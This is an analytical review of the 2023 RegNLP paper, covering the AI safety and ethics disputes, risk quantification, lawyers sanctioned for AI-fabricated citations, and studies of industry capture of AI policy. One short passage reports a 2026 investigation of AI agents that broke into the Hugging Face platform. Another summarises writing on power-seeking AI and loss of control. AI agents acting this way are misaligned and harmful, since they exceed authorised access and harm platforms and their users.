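# Regulation and NLP (RegNLP): the 2023 proposal by Catalina Goanta and colleagues for taming large language models

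## The 2023 debate on language models and the paper's starting point

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that makes computers handle human language. Its best-known products are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language; ChatGPT runs on one. By 2023, governments in Europe and North America were working out how to regulate these models, and a growing number of NLP researchers were writing about how to do it. In *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP): Taming Large Language Models* (2023), five academics argued that these researchers mostly ignored regulation studies, the scholarship on why rules arise, how they work and how regulators use evidence. They proposed a new field, RegNLP, to connect NLP with regulation studies.

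Five researchers wrote *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*. Two are legal scholars, Catalina Goanta, then at Utrecht University, and Sofia Ranchordás, then at Tilburg University. The other three are computer scientists who in 2023 worked at the universities of Sheffield (Nikolaos Aletras), Copenhagen (Ilias Chalkidis) and Maastricht (Gerasimos Spanakis). Goanta and colleagues posted the text on 9 October 2023 on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers ahead of formal publication. On 9 December they presented it as a poster in Singapore at EMNLP, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing. They were telling an audience of mostly computer scientists, roughly, that they had entered another discipline without reading its literature. The paper contains no experiment and relies on its reasoning, a good part of which concerns a public dispute that was then about six months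 old.

### The letters and the summit

The dispute was years old, but it gained wide press attention on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. They also wanted new authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits and certification, and liability for harm. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed in March, and the institute's count later passed 31,000.

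Some of the sharpest objections came from people whose work was cited in the letter's footnotes. One footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of ever-larger language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth colleague. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell responded that ignoring harms already under way is "a privilege that some of us don't have". The four also responded through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* said that the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

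A second, much shorter text followed on 30 May. It was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Unlike the March letter, the sentence proposed no policy, which probably made it easier for people with very different ideas about policy to sign. In the release, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, also described malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks.

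The researchers who stressed present damage also addressed regulators. In April, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, together with Gebru and several others, released a policy brief on the AI Act, the EU's then unfinished law on artificial intelligence. According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 people and institutions signed in support. The brief concerned general purpose AI, meaning models without one specific use. Kak, West and their co-authors argued that many risks arise while a company is choosing its data and designing the model, and that firms that later build products on the model lack the access and resources to remove them. They therefore wanted the law to cover the original developer and to stop it from passing responsibility to those firms with a standard legal disclaimer. They also asked for a broad definition of general purpose AI, because a law about chatbots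 alone would soon be outdated. Goanta and colleagues cite this brief as the ethics side's guidance to the European Parliament.

On 7 June, the British government announced a global summit on AI safety for that autumn. Its announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the extinction warning of the week before. Goanta and colleagues cite the summit alongside an American and European promise, made right after the same warning, to draft an AI code of conduct "within weeks". They conclude that intense public conflict was nudging regulators towards "reactionary public relations activities" when they should have been collecting expertise from a broader set of researchers.

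The timing fits that reading but doesn't establish it. The summit was announced only eight days after the extinction statement, and British officials plainly had the statement in mind. But the announcement also refers to discussions among the G7 leaders in May, and to a meeting that month between the prime minister and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The government was therefore interested, and the executives had access to it, before the statement appeared. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November (dates from Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance*, 2023), after the paper appeared online and before it was presented in Singapore.

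### Safety, ethics and "Doomism"

Goanta and colleagues sort most of these speakers into two movements. Their "AI Safety movement" consists of people, including technology executives and AI researchers, who warn of existential risk, publish open letters and meet regulators. Their "AI ethics movement" consists of researchers from various disciplines and civil society activists, who warn about harms such as bias. A footnote adds a third label, "AI Doomism", for a position they separate from the safety movement and describe as "flirting with conspiracy theories", without saying which theories they mean. Their only example is an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thought the pause letter did not go nearly far enough.

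In the paper's only figure, headed "Regulatory Capture in AI Governance", Goanta and colleagues depict safety, ethics and doomism as overlapping groups that all capture AI regulation, meaning that they steer rules away from the public interest and towards particular groups. The text is less even-handed than the figure, calling the ethics movement's warnings "compelling" and the safety movement's solutions "industry-friendly". "Industry-friendly" fits some of what executives were telling legislators in 2023, but it fits the pause letter badly, even though the paper uses the letter as an example of the safety movement. The letter called for a moratorium, mandatory audits and liability, which most companies do not ask for.

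These labels are the paper's, and many of the people it applies them to would reject them. Bender did so in July 2023, in a post that OODA Loop excerpted. When two journalists asked her about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, she called the word ahistorical because the two groups had never been one. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to the words "safety" and "ethics" themselves. They argue that concern for people in the far future is a position in moral philosophy, so "ethics" can hardly describe only one side, and that a person whom the police treat unfairly because of a biased system has a safety problem in the ordinary sense.

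Bristow and colleagues accept that there is a real disagreement, mainly over how likely people are to build autonomous AI systems they cannot control. Those who think this likely and those who think the chance negligible will disagree about urgency and funding. Yet the two groups often back the same policies, and opinion on many other questions, such as open-source models or the concentration of power in AI companies, doesn't split the same way. Some people also agreed publicly across this divide. VentureBeat reported in 2023 on a statement against AI harms whose signatories included both Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared the statement, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warrant urgent attention.

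More recent evidence on the division comes from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which compares the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. Of these, 1,770 came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 were on AI safety, mostly from the websites of selected labs and researchers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, the safety papers more with anticipating what increasingly capable systems might do. Transparency, reproducibility and weak governance were concerns in both groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh divided the papers by origin before comparing them, so their study can't establish whether two camps is the right number. It is better evidence that the two groups have a fair amount in common, which counts against treating safety and ethics as rival interests with nothing to agree on.

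### What counts as regulation

So many people in this debate were calling for regulation that, Goanta and colleagues complain, the word was losing its meaning. They adopt a definition from Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, which in paraphrase describes regulation as an organised and intentional attempt to manage another person's behaviour to solve a collective problem. In *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008), Black wrote of "sustained and focused attempts to change the behavior of others", usually through rules or norms combined with some legal or non-legal means of putting them into effect. The need for such means distinguishes regulation from an open letter, whose signatories can only request action.

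The definition also does not require the state to be involved, unlike an older one by the sociologist Philip Selznick. One of Black's examples is the Equator Principles, a set of standards for sustainable development that many banks impose on borrowers who want to build dams or pipelines. The banks act as the regulators, since no government backs the principles and no single organisation is in charge of interpreting them. By the same reasoning, an AI company regulates when it forbids its customers to use a model for fraud and cuts off those who do.

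This breadth lets Goanta and colleagues include both binding law and "soft" regulation. For binding law, they mention the EU's Digital Services Act and India's ban on TikTok. Soft regulation can't be enforced in court but still shapes what an industry does, as with the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI or a profession's own code of conduct. The code that American and European officials promised in mid-2023 would have been soft regulation, as would the "shared safety protocols" that the pause letter's signatories wanted labs to write.

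Public interest theories hold that lawmakers make such rules because markets fail, and that they ought to do so for everyone's benefit. One common failure is an imbalance of information. A hospital that buys a language model does not know what its developer put into it, for example, so a lawmaker might require disclosure. Private interest theories hold that rules emerge from individuals and groups pursuing their own advantage. A large developer might welcome an expensive licence because its smaller rivals could not afford one. (Goanta and colleagues call these theories "prescriptive" but say in the next sentence that they offer no prescriptions; presumably they meant "descriptive".) The two kinds of theory can lead to quite different readings of the same event. When an AI executive asks a legislature for regulation, someone using the first kind would see an expert helping lawmakers to understand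 a problem, while someone using the second would check what the company stands to gain. Goanta and colleagues' worry about capture fits the private interest theories.

The "pacing gap" is the lag between fast-moving technology and slower rule-making, and the AI Act is a good example. The European Commission's original draft effectively exempted developers of general purpose models from several requirements, as the Mozilla Foundation pointed out. In 2022, according to Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, introduced new language to deal with such systems. In the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT's release, negotiators were still arguing over the category while millions of people used the product.

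The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British historian of science. To control a technology, regulators need to know what it will do and have the power to change it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how the conditions that favor one tend to hinder the other. Suppose a school system is considering a language model as a tutor. Before signing a contract, officials can set whatever terms they like, but they have little idea how the tutor will affect children. Five years later they know much more, but the tutor is harder to change because teachers, budgets and lesson plans all depend on it.

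Goanta and colleagues describe the second half of the dilemma differently. In their version, regulators hesitate early because they lack information, and by the time more is known, the rules may be obsolete because the technology has moved on. This is closer to the pacing gap, and it leaves out what makes Collingridge's point a dilemma, which is that regulators lose leverage by waiting. The slip is small but a little awkward in a paper that faults NLP researchers for borrowing from regulation studies without reading deeply. It is more awkward because the paper's source for the dilemma is Genus and Stirling (2018), who found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars of responsible innovation cite Collingridge far more often than they engage with his work.

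### The two main claims

From this starting point, Goanta and colleagues put forward two ideas. The first is that NLP research on regulation needs a multidisciplinary framework, drawing on regulation studies and neighbouring disciplines such as law, economics and environmental science, with methods that all of them recognise. For instance, an NLP researcher who calls a model risky should know that risk regulators usually mean the probability of an event multiplied by its impact. This is a claim about the quality of research, and it would hold even if no politician read that research.

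Goanta and colleagues' second idea is that a more coordinated field could bring "more transparency, representation, and trustworthiness" to its dealings with policy-makers than the most visible voices of 2023 did. They fear that these voices do not represent the "silent majority" of NLP researchers. They give some suggestive figures on who gets heard. When the European Commission took comments on its AI Act proposal between April and August 2021, it received 303 contributions. Businesses and business associations sent 52% of them, and academic and research institutions sent 6%, or about 18.

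Those figures are decent evidence that researchers were thinly represented in a formal process that was open to them. They don't show what the silent majority thinks, and Goanta and colleagues cite no survey that does. The second claim also doesn't follow from the first. NLP researchers could know regulation studies well and still disagree about extinction, bias and what to do about either. A coordinated field would then have to decide whose view to present to the regulator. It would also be another organised group with a message for policy-makers, and Goanta and colleagues themselves include academics among the groups capable of capture.

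## What the paper says about risk, and how it holds up

### The argument

Goanta and colleagues argue for regulation studies mainly through the topic of risk, starting with public spending. A regulator who orders a safeguard makes somebody pay for it, and so needs to know how much spending is proportionate to the danger. Risk regulators, especially in environmental policy, usually quantify the danger by multiplying probability by impact. Both figures are estimates, so the regulator also needs to know how uncertain they are. Goanta and colleagues observe that computer scientists who write about the risks of LLMs rarely work like this, and conclude that the research suffers from a "credibility crisis", which may affect regulation.

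The paper uses "uncertainty" in two senses. In the first, from an encyclopedia of management, a decision-maker faces risk when she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and uncertainty when she doesn't. In the second, from the zoologist John Krebs, uncertainty reflects how accurately someone can assess a risk. The two definitions lead to different advice, though Goanta and colleagues present Krebs's as a more technical wording of the same idea. Under Krebs's definition, the regulator has an estimate, perhaps a bad one, and can try to improve it. Under the encyclopedia's, a regulator facing uncertainty can't start the calculation because she has no probability to multiply.

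Suppose that a public agency's language model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 10 million euros of harm. The expected loss is 10,000 euros a year, so a safeguard that removes the danger for less than that is worth buying. Now suppose that experts can say only that the probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. The expected loss could then be anywhere from 100 euros to 1 million euros a year, and the agency couldn't tell whether a safeguard that costs 20,000 euros a year was worth buying.

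The regulator can still use the method. A safeguard that costs 50 euros is worth buying at any probability in the range, and one that costs 2 million never is. For the one that costs 20,000, she can divide 20,000 by 10 million to get 1 in 500. She then only has to find out whether the probability is above or below that figure, which may be much easier than finding the probability itself. She can also compare the possible mistakes. On average, refusing the safeguard costs 980,000 euros if the true probability is 1 in 10, and buying it wastes 19,900 euros if the true probability is 1 in 100,000.

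But the formula doesn't determine how much weight she should give each end of the range. If she mostly trusts the figure of 1 in 1,000 but sees a 2% chance that the truth is 1 in 10, her expected loss is 29,800 euros and she should buy. If she puts that chance at 0.5%, her expected loss is 14,950 euros and she shouldn't. The decision depends on how likely she thinks the higher figure is, and two competent experts could easily disagree about that.

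Environmental regulators have argued about this situation for decades. One answer is the precautionary principle, which allows a government to act against a serious threat before scientists have established how probable it is. Critics say the principle can justify banning almost anything. Goanta and colleagues recommend environmental regulation as a model, so it is odd that they never discuss the principle.

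The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from poor methods to lost credibility and bad policy. Goanta and colleagues cite no policy-maker who dismissed research on LLMs because of its methods. If anything, events in 2023 suggest the opposite, since the one-sentence extinction statement contained no method and the British government still took notice within days. Poor methods may well lead to poor policy, but perhaps because officials trust weak work too readily.

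### The two papers it criticises

Goanta and colleagues criticize *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) more mildly. The paper sorts 21 risks into six areas, from hate speech to environmental harm. Goanta and colleagues count it among the most comprehensive overviews but object that it lacks a systematic search of the disciplines it draws on. They cite PRISMA, a set of guidelines for reporting systematic reviews, as the standard. Reviewers who follow it name the databases and search terms they used, explain why they excluded papers and count the papers left at each stage, so that others can check the search.

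This description of the taxonomy is correct. Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, held workshops with the company's researchers to think of possible risks, then read widely to fill the gaps. They list the fields they read in, including gender studies, philosophy and political science, but give no search terms or rules for including a paper. In an earlier, longer report, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) also mention adding risks from their "own experience and expertise".

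The criticism is only half fair. Weidinger and colleagues were partly trying to anticipate harms that had not happened yet, and a literature search finds only harms that somebody has already written about. They separate "observed" risks from "anticipated" ones and give evidence for the observed ones, such as a test in which the model GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. They also ask for new risk assessment tools and methods from the social sciences, so they had noticed much of what Goanta and colleagues complained about a year later. Their paper is built around "responsible innovation", one of the frameworks that Goanta and colleagues recommend to NLP researchers.

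Two other weaknesses seem more serious. The workshops took place inside a single company that builds these models, and the taxonomy contains no probabilities, so a regulator could learn from it what to look for but not how much to spend. Weidinger and colleagues do point out, as Goanta and colleagues don't, that even after risks are measured, someone must still decide what counts as "safe enough". The answer may differ between a hospital and a video game.

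Goanta and colleagues direct their harsher criticism, of making strong projections "without any scientific rigor whatsoever", at *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) of the Center for AI Safety. They make it in one sentence and point to no particular passage. Hendrycks and colleagues state in a first-page footnote that they are writing for a wide audience in a simplified style. They cover malicious use, races between developers, accidents in organisations and loss of control over AI systems, and illustrate these dangers with short invented stories.

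Some passages by Hendrycks and colleagues deserve the criticism. On engineered pandemics, they start from an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens. They then state that the chance of a pandemic that kills millions is proportional to the number of such people, and conclude that AI assistants could increase the risk by orders of magnitude. Their conclusion depends on this proportionality, but they give no evidence for it. The risk would grow in proportion only if the people who gained this ability through AI were, on average, as capable and as inclined to do harm as today's specialists. Elsewhere they call the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "too high" and suggest that a chance under 0.001% per century would be negligible, but they never estimate the present chance.

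Still, "whatsoever" goes too far. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their discussion of how an AI system's goals might drift is the most speculative part, and they describe their premises about power-seeking AI as "plausible but not certain". Their chapter on organisations borrows a good deal from safety engineering. It includes the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect layers of defence catch some of one another's failures, and research on "high reliability organizations", whose staff study near misses to prevent disasters. This is quite close to the kind of reading Goanta and colleagues want from NLP researchers. This material is also useful without a precise probability of disaster, because a company can investigate its near misses whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

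### What later systematic work supplied

Within a year, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) systematically searched for existing lists of AI risks to compile *The AI Risk Repository*, which the journal *Patterns* published in updated form in 2026. They registered their protocol in advance, found 17,288 articles and screened 7,945, using software that helped them judge when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Expert recommendations later brought the total to 74 documents, from which they extracted 1,725 risks.

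This gives regulators a much better overview of the risks. Slattery and colleagues distinguish 24 kinds of risk, and the average list covered eight, so an official who relied on a single list would probably miss most of the 24. Only 7% of the lists dealt with the dangers of several AI systems interacting. But Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks". Their percentages measure how often authors mention a risk, not how likely it is, so the regulator in the invented example would still have no probability to multiply.

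The repository is also decent evidence for Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy, because Slattery and colleagues adapted it to build their own classification. They mainly added an area for failures and dangerous capabilities of AI systems themselves, parts of which Weidinger and colleagues had deliberately left to other authors. Ilias Chalkidis, one of the five researchers who proposed RegNLP, has since come to view the taxonomy more favourably too. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) call it "seminal" and use the repository's update of it.

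*Brainrot* also gives a reason to be cautious about quantified risk. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to users' thinking and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots. One possible explanation, in their perception, is that these harms are less "tangible" than, for example, toxic language, which researchers can often identify in a single message. If they are right, a regulator who waits for numbers will tend to act on the harms that are easiest to count.

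Risk may be easier to quantify for one use of a model at a time. Goanta and colleagues praise *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, in which Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue that taxonomies are "invaluable for mapping the harm landscape" but too broad for assessing individual risks. In their example, false information may be a high risk when someone asks a model about politics but a low one when someone uses it to write fiction. A single estimate for misinformation from language models would average over cases that have little in common.

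### IVF, modified crops and alarms that faded

Goanta and colleagues also draw lessons from earlier technologies. In the 1970s and 1980s, many people condemned in-vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, as inhumane. In the 2000s, European and North American media covered genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in alarming terms. They argue that in both cases the alarm overshadowed scientific expertise, and that regulation later helped the technology become "mundane". They don't suggest that LLMs pose the same level of risk or need the same level of regulation. They want researchers to learn from the past how to tell a moral panic from a real problem.

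The paper's two examples, the alarms over IVF and GMOs, both faded. It is hard to learn to tell false alarms from true ones without examples of both. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about the harm from asbestos dust, but Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. Someone who had studied only alarms that faded would have had little reason to listen to her.

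The two examples are also messier than the paper makes them look. Many objections to IVF were moral, and no measurement of risk could have answered them. In Britain, public worry helped bring about a committee of inquiry and then, in 1991, a dedicated regulator, so it arguably helped make IVF ordinary. Genetically modified crops are ordinary in much of the Americas, but in 2015 more than half of the EU's member states opted out of growing them.

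The comparison looks even weaker in 2026. That August, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published its investigation of AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One incident is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but harmful action by AI agents is now an observed risk.

### Comparing LLM risks with other risks

Goanta and colleagues use the term "risk relativization" for putting the risks of LLMs into perspective by looking at other areas of policy. They point to the UK's 2020 National Risk Register, in which the government grouped possible emergencies under six themes, including malicious attacks, environmental hazards and major accidents. They seem to expect the comparison to make LLMs look less alarming, but a comparison can also make a risk look larger, as when the signatories of the extinction statement put AI alongside pandemics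 and nuclear war.

The register's later history shows how difficult the comparison is. In the August 2023 edition, published two months before the paper, the government described AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term pressure on the economy, society or security rather than a sudden emergency. It plotted emergencies on a grid of likelihood and impact but left chronic risks off it. In 2025 it published a separate analysis of chronic risks, including AI. An official asking whether AI deserves more money than flood defences would therefore find that the government recognises AI as a risk but does not place it on the grid it uses for floods.

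Goanta and colleagues' other example works better. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, a New York lawyer submitted a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Goanta and colleagues ask whether this is a new danger, given that legal and professional rules already cover negligent lawyers. On 22 June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm a total of $5,000. He relied on an existing rule of federal procedure that makes lawyers answerable for what they file, so he needed no law about AI.

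The rules were less effective at preventing a repetition. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped the publicity would stop lawyers from making the same mistake, but two years later, in a post titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. The post discussed a database of the same name, in which the French lawyer Damien Charlotin collects legal decisions about content made up by generative AI. In June 2025, eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) put the total at 149. By 23 November 2026 it was 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. In Britain alone, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

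Judges have kept punishing lawyers under their ordinary powers. One fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. Such payments matter because much of the harm falls on other people. A New York judge quoted by AFP warned that invented citations waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court.

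The total of 2,334 doesn't measure risk in the paper's sense. Charlotin can count only the fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about, his coverage is best for the United States, and nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. He thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The quarterly count also fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November, though Charlotin may yet find more cases from recent months. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the developers did more to reduce the problem than the fines did.

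Professional rules also don't cover everyone who files documents in court. eDiscovery Today noted that the oldest case then in the database was a ruling against a plaintiff without a lawyer, issued eight days before the *Mata* sanction. The blogger guestposter (2026), in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, quotes a *Guardian* report that most of that year's AI errors in court came from people without legal qualifications who represented themselves, often in employment tribunals. Courts can penalise these litigants too, but the litigants have no licence to lose and mostly no training in checking citations. Existing rules were enough to hold lawyers responsible, as Goanta and colleagues expected. But the chatbot's accuracy matters more for someone who uses it because she can't afford a lawyer, and rules about professional negligence do nothing to improve it.

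## Who captures AI policy: the 2023 claim and later studies

### A wide idea of capture

Goanta and colleagues' fear that a few visible voices will steer AI policy depends on an unusually broad idea of regulatory capture. The term usually refers to capture by an industry. The economist George Stigler, whom *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, held that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. Goanta and colleagues accept that this happens but add that civil society groups and, increasingly, academics can capture regulation too. These groups may have no money to offer, but they have cultural influence, which works when officials come to see a problem the way the group does.

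However, nearly all the paper's evidence is about industry. *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI sent European regulators a white paper suggesting a narrow reading of when a general purpose system counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Executives from OpenAI, Hugging Face and other companies testified before the US Congress and offered what Goanta and colleagues call "industry-friendly interpretations of AI risks". In the AI Act consultation, 28% of the submissions came from individual businesses, 24% from their associations and 17% from non-governmental organisations. Business therefore made about three times as many submissions as NGOs and almost nine times as many as academics, so even if all these groups can capture regulation, they don't start with equal chances.

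None of this shows that anyone succeeded, since Goanta and colleagues don't point to a rule that changed because of the white paper or the testimony. The AI Now Institute also used its brief to tell European lawmakers how to treat general purpose AI, but it recommended the opposite approach. We can't say which of the two documents was an attempt at capture without knowing which approach serves the public, and the two sides disagreed about that.

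### Does capture need an industry?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture more narrowly in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence in the United States. They count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers brought it about. By this definition, it isn't capture when a company persuades a legislature to pass a good law, or when a professor or an activist persuades it to pass a bad one without a company behind them. Academics appear mainly as go-betweens, for instance when a company funds a laboratory whose research then sways an official.

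Wei and colleagues cite Goanta and colleagues' paper as part of a public discourse on capture that they call incomplete. They complain that commentators mention capture in passing, ignore how it happens, or think only of large companies that want strict rules to keep out competitors. This criticism fits the 2023 paper only loosely, since the paper suggests how capture might happen and defines it more broadly than Wei and colleagues do.

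Wei and colleagues also say scholars agree that capture requires industry influence, and cite a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó. Goanta and colleagues cite the same review for their own definition. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes a broad definition from the review, in which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". This definition is closer to Goanta and colleagues' usage, so scholars seem to agree less than Wei and colleagues suggest.

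Suppose a regulator forbids hospitals to use a diagnostic model that is safe and useful. A rival developer might have asked for the ban, or a doctors' association that feared for its members' incomes, or a famous professor who sincerely but wrongly believed the model was dangerous. Patients lose the same amount in each case, but only the rival developer clearly fits Wei and colleagues' definition, since their study is about the AI industry.

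Leaving out the doctors is hard to justify. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of many established groups, including those in health care, education, law and media. Any of them might want a regulator to protect its income at the public's expense.

The professor, by contrast, gains nothing from the ban except being listened to. Calling that capture means little more than saying that a regulator took bad advice. The same goes for many people in the safety and ethics movements, who believe that the policies they want are in the public interest. An opponent would have to show that they are mistaken before accusing them of capture, and the accusation would then add nothing to that criticism.

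Wei and colleagues face a similar problem, because they also need to know what the public interest is. The experts they interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Still, one can at least check whether a company stood to make money.

How capture is defined affects the remedy. Wei and colleagues want to give civil society groups more access to policymakers to counterbalance industry. Under Goanta and colleagues' definition, this would let in more groups that could capture the regulator. It seems best to count any group with a material stake as a potential source of capture, whether it is inside or outside the AI industry, and to treat unrepresentative scientific advice as a separate problem. That problem may well be serious, but rules on lobbying and conflicts of interest would do little about a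 professor who has a large following and sincerely believes the advice they give.

### How industry exerts influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed their experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in or around Congress, at universities and research organisations, and in American and European civil society. None was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

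| Channel | Example | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Framing regulation as a way to lose an "AI arms race" with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding laboratories and professorships | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details of training data | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and well-known executives | 7 |
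| Media capture | Sponsored articles, jointly hosted events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money for candidates who oppose regulation | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Slowing down a standards body | 1 |
| Information overload | Flooding an agency with comments | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about its influence. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a company already needed a "billion-dollar training run" to compete. This counts against the suspicion that an AI executive who asks for regulation wants to shut out smaller rivals. Several interviewees explained such requests differently, for example as a company's attempt to turn its existing practices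 into law so that only its competitors would have to change.

These counts reflect what a small group of experts considered important, and the prepared table may have prompted some of the answers. But other figures in the study support the general picture. In 2023, industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI. One interviewee mentioned that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry, a figure from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Business accounted for 52% of the AI Act submissions in 2021. The last two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that industry's lead is larger in meetings, which require an appointment, than in written submissions, which anyone can send.

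In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for industry influence in the news and also found that the control of agendas and narratives stood out. Birhane and several of her co-authors work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The team listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and used the list to label 100 articles. Of these, 25 came from the researchers' own collection and 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the final AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms, most often attempts to shape public discourse or knowledge, and evasion of existing law. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

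The total of 249 instances is easy to misread. The result depends heavily on who selects the articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of those the researchers collected but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. Two people labelled each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Some of the instances also aren't capture in Wei and colleagues' sense. For example, a company that ignores copyright law doesn't change policy by doing so.

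Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure the extent of capture, but they conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. A count of news reports is not enough to support that conclusion. They may be right on other grounds, such as the political donations and lobbying they describe elsewhere in the paper.

Their definition, like Wei and colleagues', covers only corporate influence, so neither study could have found capture by activists or academics. Under Goanta and colleagues' definition, the AI Accountability Lab could itself be a source of capture, because it is a group of academics, with funding from charitable foundations, that urges governments to act.

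### What commenters put in front of regulators

US federal agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before making it final. Anyone can comment, so the comments can be used to compare industry with everyone else. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 40 AI-related dockets (proposed rules or requests for information) that led to some government response. Of the 13,698 comments, they kept 2,664 after removing those shorter than two pages, near-identical copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text.

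Tran and colleagues examined what evidence each kind of commenter cited. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against 101 hand-annotated comments. For citing sentences, links and references, the model's F1 scores were between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 means it found every item and added no false ones. They then classified 26,540 citations by type, mostly with fixed rules such as checking for a government web address. A second model searched the web for the citations that the rules couldn't classify. The researchers checked 623 of its high-confidence answers and found that 620 were correct.

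Businesses cited less than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited about as much research as businesses but more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

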